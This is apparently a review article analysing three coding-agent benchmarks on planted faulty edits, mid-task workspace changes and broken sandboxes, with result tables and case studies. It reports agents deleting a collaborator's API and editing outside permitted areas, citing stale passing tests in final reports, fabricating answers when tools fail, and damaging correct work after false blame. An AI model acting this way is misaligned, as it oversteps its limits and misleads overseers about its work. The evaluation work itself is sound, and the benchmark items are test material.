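| Condition | GPT 5.5 | GLM 5.1 | MiniMax M2.7 | Qwen 3.7 Max |
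|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages only, up to three | −2.0 | +2.5 | 0.0 | +3.0 |
| Silent edit, up to three times | −1.0 | −4.0 | −9.5 | −2.5 |
| Edit and message, once | −3.0 | +1.5 | −12.0 | −2.5 |
| Edit and message, up to three times | −2.0 | −1.5 | −12.0 | −3.0 |
| Edit and message, up to five times | −3.5 | −1.5 | −16.5 | −5.0 |

Messages alone had no consistent effect, while the silent edit lowered success for all four models. On average, success rose 0.9 points with messages alone, fell 4.3 with the silent edit, and fell 4.6 with both. These averages support the conclusion of Tan and colleagues, in a summary posted with the paper, that the edit causes the drop, not the message.

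The evidence for individual models is much weaker. Each condition had only one run of the 200 tasks. One task is worth half a point, so GPT 5.5's drop of 1.0 is two tasks. Qwen 3.7 Max scored 3 points higher with misleading messages, probably by chance, which suggests that chance can shift a score by about that much. Only MiniMax M2.7's losses are clearly larger than that.

A single delivery cannot undo an agent's earlier correction of the edit. In the same table, it causes an average loss of 4.0 points, compared with 4.6 for up to three deliveries and 6.6 for up to five. Reapplication therefore adds to the damage, particularly for MiniMax M2.7, but most of the loss in the default setting would probably occur without it.

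Another control tested whether any outside change disrupts the agent. The harness inserted a small piece of the correct fix, too little to solve the task. Average success across seven models and three runs barely changed, going from 75.1% to 75.0%, whereas the conflicting edits lowered it by 7.2 points for the same models. Edits that don't conflict therefore do little damage, but the comparison is not quite even, because the harness inserted the helpful piece only once, and only after the agent had already changed that part of the code. A neutral edit on the same schedule as the conflicting one would have better isolated the effect of the conflict.

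### Noticing the edit and repairing it

To find out why agents failed, Tan and colleagues examined all 526 faulted runs in which a model failed a task it had solved without the fault. Two separate calls to GPT 5.5 classified each run from its commands, final code and test results, with the name of the model that produced it withheld. The two calls agreed on the main cause in 93.9% of cases, and a third call settled the rest. Agreement between two calls to the same model shows that the labels are consistent, but not that they are correct.

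In 63.3% of these failures, the conflicting code was still active at the end. In 13.9%, the agent had replaced it with other incorrect code. In 11.6%, the agent fixed the code correctly in one place but missed some of the connected code, and in 5.5% the decisive mistake was elsewhere.

The 63.3% figure covers all failures in which the agent kept the conflicting code, not only those in which it did not notice the edit. The agent may never have seen the code, may have seen it and thought it was correct, or may have had doubts and obeyed the user. The final code looks the same in all three cases. Because the figure is a share of failures rather than of all faulted runs, it does not mean that agents keep the edit most of the time.

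The conflict remained in more than 70% of the audited failures of the two MiniMax models and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but in only 17.2% of Claude Opus 4.8's. Claude had removed or revised the edit in 79.3% of its failures, and its most common problem was a wrong replacement. Models that revised the edit more often tended to have smaller drops, with a rank correlation of 0.80 across the nine models. That is a small sample, and the correlation may only reflect stronger models doing better on both measures.

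A smaller sample gives a clearer view of what agents did after the last insertion. Tan and colleagues took ten faulted runs per model, all with three insertions, and chose five successes and five failures where they could. For Claude they had to take seven successes and three failures. The agent acted against the edit in 64 of the 90 runs, and 18 of those still failed, or 28%. Those counts are enough to reconstruct the full breakdown:

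| What the agent did after the last insertion | Solved | Unresolved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acted against the edit | 46 | 18 | 64 |
| Kept it, or did not commit either way | 1 | 25 | 26 |
| Total | 47 | 43 | 90 |

Only one run succeeded without the agent acting against the edit. This is expected, because the edits usually make even the correct fix fail.

The 28% comes from a sample that the researchers deliberately filled almost halfway with failures, whereas only about a third of faulted runs failed in the main experiment. Reweighting the table to that proportion gives a failure rate of roughly 18% among agents that acted against the edit. About 26% of clean runs also fail, so some of the 18 agents may have dealt with the planted bug and then failed for ordinary reasons. As in the invented example earlier, the agents that resisted may also have had easier tasks. Even so, the table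 suggests that the bigger problem for most models is that the agent doesn't challenge the edit at all.

The number of tests did not distinguish successful runs from failed ones. Among the runs that acted against the edit, successful and failed runs both had a median of one test after the last insertion. GPT 5.5, GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2.6 each averaged about four tests, but they acted against the edit in 90%, 60% and 80% of their sampled runs, respectively. A test helps only if it exercises the behaviour the edit broke and the agent interprets the result correctly.

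### One task with and without the edit

In one run on a Django bug, Claude Opus 4.8 noticed the intervention, wrote the correct fix and still failed. Django can display a group of similar forms on one page, each with an optional delete box. It also builds a blank form as a template for new entries, and this template has no position in the group. Under one combination of settings, Django tries to compare the missing position with a number and crashes.

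The fix is to check that a position exists before comparing it. The planted edit adds a delete box to the template, which those settings are supposed to prevent. In simplified form, the final code contained both:

```python
# Claude's correct fix
if can_delete and (extra_can_delete or
                   (position is not None and position < existing_forms)):
    add_delete_box()

# The planted edit
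if can_delete and position is None and not extra_can_delete:
    add_delete_box()
```

In the clean run, Claude solved the task with five commands, including one edit and two tests.

In the faulted run, the user said in the first message that the problem was already fixed and asked Claude to keep the new code. Claude took the message for a prompt injection, an attempt by an outsider to insert instructions into the text a model reads. It checked the code itself, but searched only for the faulty line. The search printed only matching lines, so it could not show the block added just below.

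After the second message, Claude again dismissed the text as an attack, correctly observed that the faulty line was unchanged, and wrote the right fix. After the third, it ran a script to check its work. The script showed a delete box on the template form. Claude took this as the intended behaviour and finished.

The file now held the correct fix followed by three copies of the planted block, and the hidden tests failed. Claude had rejected the message but had not removed the code that came with it. Claude ran two tests in each run. The tests in the faulted run showed the bug, but Claude misread the result.

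Four models failed in a similar way on another Django task. The planted edit made a function return early for every database except the default one. GLM 5.1 correctly repaired the line that saved to the wrong database, but left the early return above it, so the repaired line never ran for non-default databases.

### Bug detection or deference to the user

An agent that keeps the edit may be following instructions. In the messages, the user asks it to build on their code, and by the third delivery insists on it. A programmer would probably stop reverting a change, even one they thought was wrong, if their manager had restored it twice and said to leave it alone. If agents behave the same way, the 7.7-point drop measures obedience as well as failure to detect bugs.

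OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, a guide for developers, recommends a prompt that forbids the agent to revert changes it did not make unless the user asks. If the agent notices unexpected changes, it must stop and ask how to proceed. An agent that followed these rules in SWE-Touch would leave the planted edit in place and fail the hidden tests, and Tan and colleagues give no credit for reporting the conflict.

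The published SWE-Touch runs include fairly clear cases of deference. One task asks the agent to end an automatic conversion of certain data tables in the astronomy library Astropy. The planted edit preserves the conversion for one type of array, and the user defends the edit as necessary for compatibility. Qwen 3.7 Max treated it as part of the specification and planned around it. GPT 5.5 inspected the local changes so that it would not revert them by accident. Both models saw the edit and kept it. Whether they were wrong to do so depends on whether the original issue or the user's latest message has priority. The hidden tests enforce the original issue.

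The message-only condition does little to answer this objection. Messages alone did no consistent harm, but this mainly shows that the interruption is harmless. The user asks the agent to keep code that does not exist, so the agent has nothing to defer to.

Bad advice about a decision the agent has to make can do much more damage. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) left the code unchanged and added a plausible but wrong suggestion to the task description, such as the wrong file or cause. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT 5.5 fell from 80.5% to 64.0% and Claude Opus 4.8 from 90.0% to 75.5%. These are the two models that lost almost nothing in SWE-Touch. The experiments used different harnesses and samples. Advice at the start can also shape the whole search for a solution, whereas a message in SWE-Touch arrives after the agent has found the relevant code. Still, the small effect of messages in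 SWE-Touch does not show that these models are generally hard to mislead.

When Wu and colleagues classified the cases in which models followed a user's bad advice, by far the most common type was accepting the suggestion as fact without examining it, at 66.7% of cases for Claude Opus 4.8 and 89.3% for GPT 5.5. Explicit appeals to the user's authority accounted for about 2% for each model. If the same holds in SWE-Touch, much of what looks like deference is a failure to check, which is close to what the benchmark is meant to measure.

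Agents can also recognise the evidence and act against it anyway. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) falsely blamed agents for later problems when their work was correct. Depending on the model, agents damaged the work in up to 60% of runs, and stronger models often did so after finding evidence that it was correct. MiniMax M2.7 had the highest rate and also had one of the largest drops in SWE-Touch. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), two agents worked in projects whose instruction files contradicted the existing code. Their choices matched the code only about 4% of the time. Adding one sentence raised that to 91.4%, and the agents then reported the conflicts they found in all 160 runs. Agents that rarely follow the code may therefore still be able to find where it conflicts with their instructions, though this does not show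 whether they had noticed the conflicts without the added sentence.

The silent edits are the best evidence that SWE-Touch also measures detection. With no message asking it to keep the edits, MiniMax M2.7 still lost 9.5 points, compared with 12.0 when there were messages. Deference could still explain some of this loss, since an agent trained to respect unexplained changes might assume they belong to the user. The silent condition was also run only once on each of four models. Repeating it with all nine models would help, as would testing a message that mentions the edit and invites the agent to correct it.

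Low deference can also make a model look more perceptive than it is. In the Django run, Claude did not believe a user was speaking. An agent that discarded every unfamiliar change would do very well in SWE-Touch without judging any of them. It would fail the SWE-Shift scenarios in which Huang and colleagues made the user's edit valid and the agent has to keep it.

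## SWE-Shift: workspaces that change partway through a task

In most SWE-Shift scenarios, the change to the workspace is legitimate, and the agent has to finish its task without undoing it. For example, a maintainer may have rewritten the function the agent is fixing, or a new process may have replaced the one the agent was using. This differs from SWE-Touch, where the user's edit is wrong and the agent has to remove it.

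### One saved run, two continuations

The agent works on the task without interference up to a scheduled point. The harness then saves everything that could affect the rest of the run: the conversation and tool output so far, the files, the state of the tools, the settings and the step counters. It restores this saved state twice, once for a clean continuation, in which the agent carries on, and once for a shifted continuation, in which the harness applies the change before the agent resumes. The agent may learn of the change from a message, a difference in the files, a changed tool response, or a query about the current state.

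Both continuations share the same history up to the change, so an agent cannot have gone wrong in only one of them before that point, which can happen in SWE-Touch. The continuations can still differ by chance after the split, because a model can choose different next steps from the same history. Huang and colleagues did not control for this or report a comparison between two clean continuations of the same save, which would have measured it.

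### Twelve kinds of change

The 120 scenarios fall into 12 families of ten.

| Family | What changes | What the agent must do |
|---|---|---|
| User implementation | A user adds valid code where the agent is working | Finish the task and keep the user's behaviour |
| User contract | A public interface or data format changes | Follow the new version and keep the required compatibility |
| Direct collaborator | A colleague changes the target code or something it calls directly | Combine both sets of changes |
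| Indirect collaborator | Code further down the chain of dependencies changes | Account for it, though the target code looks the same |
| Runtime and resources | A process, port, lock or cache changes | Work with the live one and leave unrelated resources alone |
| Tool and session | A session, permission or tool format changes, so earlier calls stop working | Find and use the current interface |
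| External effects | An operation's real outcome differs from what its response suggests | Check the record and reverse only what it may reverse |
| Disclosure | A hidden requirement becomes visible | Meet it under the same goal |
| Corrective feedback | New evidence corrects an earlier belief or repair | Apply the correction and keep it |
| Goal revision | Someone with authority changes the goal | Follow the new goal and any old requirements still in force |
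| Stale evidence | A result describes an earlier state | Obtain a current result |
| Misbound evidence | A result belongs to another request, branch or session | Trace its source and check the right one |

Huang and colleagues published detailed records of GPT-5.6 Sol working through the first 24 scenarios, which it had also helped construct. In one, the task is to make Python properties in Astropy inherit their documentation. Partway through, a maintainer moves the relevant code into a helper protected by a lock, which keeps two threads from running it at once. The helper still contains the original bug. GPT-5.6 Sol reread the file, corrected the condition inside the helper and left the lock in place, and its solution passed every check.

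Agents can find it harder to keep their code compatible with a changed interface. In a scenario based on Sphinx, a documentation generator, a user adds a new way to read the descriptions of a class's attributes. GPT-5.6 Sol read the new interface, then wrote a fix that relied on a module name that objects using the interface aren't required to have. The fix completed the original task but crashed in the compatibility check.

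The runtime scenarios change a running system as well as the code. One involves Fluentd, a program that collects and forwards logs, and waits for acknowledgements that its messages have arrived. The original task is to fix a crash that happens when Fluentd shuts down during that wait. During the run, a new worker process replaces the old one, and the code should then reject acknowledgements that belong to the old worker. GPT-5.6 Sol added a lock that fixed the crash, but its code accepted an acknowledgement from the old worker.

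When a tool session changes, a passing test may be out of date. In a scenario based on Pylint, which looks for problems in Python code, both the session and the interface for finding duplicated code change. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a repair, ran the test command it had, and cited 18 passing tests in its final report, but the repair failed the check that applied after the change.

In the evidence families, the code doesn't change. In one scikit-learn task, the source the agent uses to check whether its work is correct starts returning an old result. The agent must switch back to the current source and fetch the result again before relying on it.

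### Checking that a change matters

A scenario entered the benchmark only if it passed a series of trial runs:

- The starting repository fails the task, and a reference repair succeeds when nothing changes.
- The change does not complete the task by itself.
- A continuation that ignores the change succeeds in the clean version and fails in the shifted one.
- A repair based on the old state fails at least one check after the change.
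- Two solutions that behave differently both succeed after the change, and the reference solution uses only tools the agent has.
- The checks reject several deliberately flawed repairs.

Huang and colleagues replayed each scenario with the change at the start and at all nine scheduled positions. Requiring a second valid solution makes it less likely that the checks accept only the reference answer.

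The nine positions give 1,080 pairs of continuations per system, but the effective sample is much smaller because the scenarios use only 23 starting repositories from 17 projects, and many pairs differ only in when the change arrives. The main results have no margins of error, so gaps of a point or two between systems mean little.

### Paired success and conditional retention

For a given scenario and position, let *c* be 1 if the clean continuation succeeds and 0 if not, and let *s* be the same for the shifted continuation. The product *cs* is 1 only if both succeed. Some agents finish the task before the change is due. If replaying their work confirms this, *p* is 1, and otherwise it is 0. With weights *w* that count each family equally,

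$$\text{paired success}=\frac{\sum w\,\max(cs,\,p)}{\sum w}\qquad\qquad\text{conditional retention}=\frac{\sum w\,cs}{\sum w\,c}$$

The sums run over all scenarios and positions. Retention leaves out the credit for finishing early. That credit is why MiniMax M3's paired success rate (6.20%) is higher than its shifted success (5.97%).

GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67.35% of clean continuations and 24.79% of shifted ones, with a retention of 30.20%. It therefore succeeded in both continuations 0.3020 × 67.35 = 20.34% of the time. Its paired success is also 20.34%, so early completion added nothing. The rest follows by subtraction:

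| GPT-6 Astra | Shifted succeeds | Shifted fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean succeeds | 20.34% | 47.01% | 67.35% |
| Clean fails | 4.45% | 28.20% | 32.65% |
| Total | 24.79% | 75.21% | 100% |

In 4.45% of pairs, the agent succeeded only when something changed. This may be due to chance, or some changes may help, for example when a reviewer's message points to the right part of the code.

### Results for 17 systems

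Success rates fell for all 17 systems, by an average of 18.8 points, compared with 7.7 in SWE-Touch. The table shows nine of the systems. Each row is a model in a particular harness, so the differences are not due to the models alone.

| System | Clean | Shifted | Drop (points) | Paired success | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.35% | 24.79% | 42.56 | 20.34% | 30.20% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.01% | 18.33% | 43.68 | 16.88% | 26.02% |
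| Claude Opus 5 | 53.76% | 16.09% | 37.67 | 14.78% | 26.54% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.22% | 12.56% | 33.66 | 11.30% | 23.94% |
| Kimi K3 | 31.41% | 12.09% | 19.32 | 8.20% | 25.12% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 29.37% | 10.29% | 19.08 | 8.83% | 29.15% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20.50% | 7.97% | 12.53 | 7.10% | 34.63% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 19.47% | 5.91% | 13.56 | 5.70% | 27.84% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 11.23% | 1.16% | 10.07 | 0.90% | 6.02% |

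The strongest systems had the largest drops, mainly because they had the most clean successes to lose. Retention did not follow this pattern, and all but two weak systems kept between about a fifth and a third of their clean successes. GPT-6 Astra was more than three times as likely as Kimi K2.6 to succeed in a clean continuation, but it kept a slightly smaller share of those successes after a change.

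Chance probably accounts for little of the loss. Huang and colleagues ran the 13 systems they hosted themselves at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness by making a model always choose its most likely next token. Those systems did not retain far more than the GPT and Claude systems, as they should have if random variation between continuations were the main cause.

Paired success varied widely between families, which the averages don't show. When a user added valid code in the area the agent was editing, Kimi K3 reached 63.50% and Claude Fable 5.1 reached 60.80%. Each family is a twelfth of the total, so this one supplied 5.3 of the 8.2 points in Kimi K3's average. When a collaborator changed an indirect dependency, GPT-6 Astra scored 57.30% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 39.30%.

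The hardest families were tool and session changes and stale evidence, where all 17 systems scored zero. On runtime changes, 16 scored zero and the other scored 0.60%. Thirteen systems scored zero on disclosure, where the best score was 16.20%, and 13 scored zero on external effects, where the best was 22.10%.

One plausible reason for this split is that agents are more likely to come across some changes than others during their normal work. An agent editing a function will probably read new code in that function, but it may not learn that a session has changed or a result is out of date unless it queries a tool it has no other reason to use.

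Paired success also requires the clean continuation to succeed, so the zeros do not prove that agents can't adapt to these changes. In the published records, GPT-5.6 Sol failed the clean continuation in all four tool-session and stale-evidence scenarios. Huang and colleagues break down only paired success by family, and the overall clean rates do not show how agents performed in these two families. GPT-6 Astra could have failed every clean continuation in both and still reached 67.35% overall by averaging about 81% in the other ten families. The reference solutions show that the scenarios can be solved, but not that these agents could solve them without the changes.

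The zeros also don't explain most of GPT-6 Astra's low score. Its paired success would rise only from 20.3% to 27.1% without the two families and the runtime family, where it also scored zero.

The strongest systems did worse when the change came later. GPT-6 Astra's paired success was 20.05 points lower at the last three positions than at the first three, while GLM-5.3-Flash's was 2.97 points higher. Each position is set by the number of actions the agent has taken, so two systems may be at quite different stages of the task when the same change arrives.

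### A Django repair that removed a colleague's work

Django records changes to a database's structure as a list of operations. If one operation adds an index and a later one removes the same index, the two cancel out. The task in this scenario is to make Django drop both.

While GPT-5.6 Sol is working, a collaborator adds a small API that controls when operations may be combined. The API has an on-off setting and a method, `can_reduce_index_with`, and it also governs other uses of the operation. A correct repair must call this method before cancelling a pair.

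GPT-5.6 Sol did that at first, but a few steps later it deleted the setting and the method and replaced the call with its own comparison of the model and index names. All 39 original tests passed, but the preservation check failed because the collaborator's API was gone. The check also detected edits outside the permitted area. The same agent succeeded in the clean continuation.

SWE-bench would have counted this repair as a success, but it is a real failure because any other code that called the deleted method would now break. The agent had noticed the change, since it used the new method before deleting it. Across the eight published scenarios in which a user or collaborator changed the code, GPT-5.6 Sol likewise read or used the new code every time, but it passed every check in only four.

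Agents also overwrite one another's work outside SWE-Shift. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had two agents with different requests take turns on the same repository. In some tasks, the requests called for conflicting edits to the same code, although there was a solution that satisfied both. The second agent overwrote the first agent's work in 23% of those hand-offs. When that happened, the first request's tests passed in 37% of runs, compared with 73% when the first agent's work survived.

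The second agent overwrote the earlier edits in 30% of hand-offs when it was shown a history of them, compared with 15% when it was not. Mediratta and colleagues concluded from the transcripts that agents shown the history often compared the edits with their own request, judged them to be incorrect attempts at it, and replaced them. Without the history, agents sometimes treated the same code as existing behaviour and built on it. The Django agent may have removed the method for a similar reason, but the published record does not include its reasoning.

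### Notices, fresh state and old dialogue

To see what would help, Huang and colleagues gave five of the systems three kinds of assistance, each added to the one before:

1. a notice that something had changed
2. a read-only refresh of the current state
3. removal of all dialogue from before the change

Together, these interventions raised paired success by 5.98 to 8.71 points, to between 10.89% and 17.54%. Removing the old dialogue gave the largest single gain in four of the five systems. For MiniMax M2.7 it added 5.50 points, almost as much as its original score of 5.70%. The exception was Qwen3.8-27B, which gained slightly more from the refresh (2.89 points) than from the removal (2.63).

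The result agrees with Letta's finding that agents do worse when they receive the full history of a failed run, although here the history is the agent's own and some of it was correct until the change. Agents lost their old dialogue only after they had received the current state, so the experiment doesn't show that deleting history would help by itself. The five systems also didn't include the three strongest, since even the smallest gain would have taken those three past 17.54%.

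A simpler experiment helps explain why a notice may not be enough. In *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, agents answered 40 questions from a set of files. Each agent read a false sentence, and the experimenters then restored the true one. Claude Sonnet 5 answered 20 questions correctly with no help, 26 with an alert that a file had changed, and 36 when it had to view exactly what had changed before answering. It answered all 40 correctly when software corrected or removed the outdated text in its context.

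The alert did not always lead another model, GLM 5.2, to reread a file. The model was right in 17 of the 18 cases where it reread a file after the alert, but in only 6 of the 22 where it did not. These agents could not run commands or tests, so they had fewer ways to discover the error than a coding agent normally has.

Increasing the token budget made less difference. Each continuation in SWE-Shift normally has a budget of one million tokens. Input counts again at every step, so an agent with 50,000 tokens of history uses a twentieth of its budget each time it acts. Raising the budget from half a million tokens to four million added between 0.79 and 2.67 points per doubling. Raising it from four million to 16 million added at most 0.28 points in total, and paired success was still only 7.15% to 11.98%. Removing old dialogue also frees part of the budget, which may account for some of its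 benefit.

### How much of the failure comes from strict scoring

The scores in SWE-Shift are low even when nothing changes. DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7 solved 70% to 77% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that Tan and colleagues gave them without planted edits, but their clean success in SWE-Shift was 19% to 29%. Half the scenarios come from other benchmarks, which accounts for some of the gap. Agents are also restricted to a fixed set of file actions and named commands, without an unrestricted command line. In some scenarios they can see only the repository's status and recent edits and have no command to run tests, so they can't check a repair before submitting it.

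The scoring is also all-or-nothing. A clean continuation must pass six kinds of check, which test whether the agent completed the task, preserved existing behaviour, avoided forbidden actions, used only permitted information, followed the current goal and stayed within budget. A shifted continuation must also pass checks on recovery and fresh observation. For the fresh-observation check, the agent must look at the current state between the change and its first edit, and in some scenarios again after its last edit.

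Additional checks can lower the pass rate even if the agent is no less capable. Suppose an agent has an independent 90% chance of passing each kind of check. It would pass all six kinds in 53% of clean continuations and all eight in 43% of shifted ones.

In the 24 published records of shifted continuations, GPT-5.6 Sol passed the task check in 13 but passed every check in only 4. The other 9 met the current task but were counted as failures because they failed at least one other check.

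Whether those reasons were good ones is clearest from the scenarios that the agent solved in the clean continuation and failed in the shifted one. There were seven:

| Scenario | Task check after the change | Recorded problem |
|---|---|---|
| Django, new API from a collaborator | Passed | Deleted the API and edited outside the permitted area |
| Fluentd, replaced worker | Passed | Accepted an acknowledgement from the old worker |
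| Fluentd, second review | Failed | Stopped treating a missing acknowledgement as a failed delivery |
| scikit-learn, second review | Passed | Edited a test file outside the permitted area |
| Express, evidence from another session | Passed | Left the evidence source uncorrected and edited outside the permitted area |
| Django, newly disclosed requirement | Passed | Failed the preservation check, with no further detail |
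| Astropy, cancelled task | Failed | Reversed the outside effect but failed the task and workspace checks |

In the first three scenarios, the agent's code removed or broke something it should have left intact, and a careful reviewer would reject it. In the scikit-learn and Express scenarios, the code behaved correctly, but the agent failed because of the files it edited or the evidence it relied on. Many programmers would consider adding a test good practice. The records of the last two scenarios contain too little detail to judge.

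GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 11 clean continuations and kept 4 of those successes, or 36%. Counting the scikit-learn and Express failures as successes would raise that to 6 of 11, or 55%. Strict scoring therefore explains a substantial part of the loss in this small sample, but probably not most of it.

The fresh-observation rule is the hardest to assess. In the scikit-learn scenario with stale evidence, GPT-5.6 Sol switched back to the current source and wrote a correct repair, but never fetched the new result. It failed for that reason and for editing outside the permitted area. The repair would have satisfied a user who wanted only working code. But the agent had no current evidence that the repair was needed or correct, and the same habit would let it accept a wrong repair based on an old test result.

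## ImpasseBench: broken environments and blocked tests

In SWE-Shift, Huang and colleagues always left the agent a way to finish its task, even after tool and session changes. Chen and colleagues designed half the faults in ImpasseBench so that the agent can't finish without outside help. They take repair tasks that an agent could normally solve and break the environment, for example by making the source files read-only. The bug and its fix stay the same, but the agent may be unable to save the fix or test it.

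Carrying on is the right response to some of these faults and the wrong one to others:

| Kind of fault | Conditions | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent barrier | Read-only file system; no space to write; source files the agent can't read; source files it can't change; a missing package it can't install; sandbox lost early in the run | Try the permitted remedies, then ask for help |
| Blocked tests | Unreadable test files; damaged Python installation; sandbox lost after the agent has edited the code | Save the useful changes and say what is untested |
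| Temporary fault | One failed call to Git, the version-control program; two failed calls to the sandbox | Retry and carry on |
| No bug | The code already behaves correctly | Check, report this and change nothing |

A connection error from the sandbox, the isolated machine on which the agent's commands run, could be the start of any of three conditions in the table. The agent has to retry to find out whether the error will clear. If it doesn't, the right response depends on whether the agent has already edited the code.

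The 102 tasks come from SWE-smith, a large collection of repair tasks built on real repositories. They cover ten Python projects, with equal numbers of small, medium and large reference fixes. Ten of the twelve conditions apply to every task. The other two are the missing package, which applies to 33 tasks, and the damaged Python installation, which applies to 56. Eight models each attempted every task without a fault and under each applicable condition. They did this once with a basic set of tools and once with those tools plus one for asking a human for help. This produced 19,371 runs.

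With the basic tools, an agent ends its run by declaring the task complete, but it can mark the result as unverified and explain why, so it always has an honest way to stop. The 80-step limit was also generous, since 98.5% of runs with no fault or a temporary fault finished within it.

### When the agent has seen enough

Chen and colleagues judge whether an agent stopped too early or too late by marking the step at which its tool output contains enough evidence of the fault. For each condition, they wrote a card listing the expected errors, the observations that would reveal the cause, and the remedies worth trying. The agent never sees the card, but a program compares every command and its output with it.

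For the nine persistent and test-blocking faults, let *ℓ* be the longest unbroken series of expected failures up to step *t*, and *k* the number that the card requires. Let *d* be 1 once the output has revealed the cause. Let *r* be 1 once a required remedy has failed, or from the start if the card requires none. The evidence is sufficient at the first step where all three conditions hold:

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : \ell_t \ge k,\quad d_t = 1,\quad r_t = 1\,\}$$

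For a read-only file system, one failure is enough, because the error message includes the cause. For source files that the agent can't change, the agent must have a write refused and must also either see who owns the files or try and fail to change their permissions. Only the missing package also requires a failed attempt at a fix.

The rule for a lost sandbox is harder to defend. It requires three connection errors in a row, because the temporary version of the fault produces two and then clears. The experimenters know this, but the agent doesn't, and the third error looks the same as the first two. In a later experiment, Chen and colleagues chose not to send agents a reminder after repeated connection errors, reasoning that a lasting outage can't be told from a temporary one by such errors. Some further attempts after *t*\* are therefore reasonable for this fault, which accounts for 19%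 of the runs with persistent barriers.

### Continuing after the evidence is in

Under persistent barriers and with the basic tools, 98.6% of runs reached the point of sufficient evidence, at about step 7.5 on average. The agents then made an average of 38.9 more calls. They used up the whole budget in 33.5% of all runs, and in 34.0% of runs from task pairs in which the agent reached sufficient evidence both with and without the help tool.

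The averages combine two very different groups of models:

| Model | Mean calls after sufficient evidence | Runs that reached the limit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 10.5 | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.1 | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 14.6 | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 21.9 | 0.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.2 | 40.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.5 | 48.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0 | 90.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 67.9 | 87.1% |

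Four models account for nearly all the exhausted budgets. Their ability to repair code doesn't explain this, since both Gemini models solve more clean tasks than either Qwen model.

Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 persisted most, but in different ways. After an early loss of the sandbox, 79.3% of Kimi K2.5's later calls exactly repeated one it had already made since *t*\*. For Claude Haiku 4.5 the figure was 5.9%, so it mostly sent new commands to a machine that no longer responded.

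The 98.6% figure measures how often agents encountered a fault, not how often they noticed it. Final reports are better evidence of noticing. Averaged across the models, 48% of runs ended with a report that named the fault and cited something the agent had observed. The rate ranged from 4.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89.1% for GPT-5.6 Terra. These figures probably understate how often agents noticed the fault, because a run that reaches the limit usually has no final report and counts as a failure.

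Agents also encounter these faults easily because almost all of them produce an error message. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested general tool-using agents on faults that produce an error message and faults that don't. The agents asserted a wrong or unsupported answer in 15.3% of runs when a tool refused access with a permission error, and in 38.3% when a tool returned incomplete data that looked normal. Encounter rates near 100% should therefore not be expected for faults that leave no visible trace.

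The permission results in that study also suggest that agents can stop too soon. Only 6.6% of those runs ended with the right answer, while 78.1% ended with no answer, usually with an honest report of failure. Yet Kaynar and colleagues had built an alternative route to the answer into every task, so an honest report of failure was not the best possible result.

### Repair success with temporary faults

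Chen and colleagues score the eight models' repairs only on clean tasks and under the two temporary faults. They apply the agent's patch in a healthy environment and run the hidden tests for the reported bug, but not the tests for existing behaviour. Success is therefore a little easier than on SWE-bench. These are the results with the basic tools:

| Model | Clean | Git fails once | Sandbox fails twice |
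|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.6% | 70.6% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 70.6% | 70.6% | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.6% | 68.6% | 67.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 60.8% | 61.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.8% | 60.8% | 57.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 56.9% | 59.8% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 51.0% | 56.9% | 54.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 43.1% | 44.1% | 40.2% |
| All models | 60.8% | 61.5% | 60.0% |

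Temporary faults did almost no harm. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the largest drop, 4.9 points, or five of 102 tasks. Qwen3-Coder 480B gained six tasks under the Git fault, so differences of this size are probably due to chance.

The sandbox fault does test recovery, but the test is easy. The fault occurred at steps 4 and 5 of every run, and any agent that kept trying got past it. In one run, Kimi K2.5 hit both errors while working on the Python library astroid, resumed work at step 6 and finished at step 24 with a correct patch.

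The Git fault is weaker evidence because many agents may never have encountered it. In a later test with Qwen3-Coder 30B, Chen and colleagues had the harness retry failed Git commands automatically, and it did so in only 15 of 102 runs. If most agents complete their repairs without calling Git, their runs are effectively the same as runs without the fault.

### Repair success with blocked tests

Repair success for faults that block testing is available only for Qwen3-Coder 30B, on a separate set of 102 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For these tasks, the patch also had to preserve existing behaviour.

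| Condition | Solved | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75 of 149 | 50.3% |
| Git fails once | 53 of 102 | 52.0% |
| Sandbox fails twice | 49 of 102 | 48.0% |
| Unreadable tests | 48 of 102 | 47.1% |
| Sandbox lost after an edit | 43 of 101 | 42.6% |
| Damaged Python installation | 19 of 50 | 38.0% |

The clean runs cover the same 102 tasks and 47 others. The damaged installation excludes all Django tasks, which leaves only 50, so its lower rate may reflect harder tasks.

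Making the tests unreadable lowered this model's pass rate little, if at all, perhaps because it could still run the code and write its own tests. More surprisingly, when the agent lost access to the sandbox soon after its first edit to the source, its patch still passed 42.6% of the time. The agent may have done slightly more than make one edit before losing access, since one command can contain several edits and a test. Even so, most of the tasks this model can solve seem to need little revision after the first edit. The pass rate could fall further for stronger models, or for models that rely more on testing.

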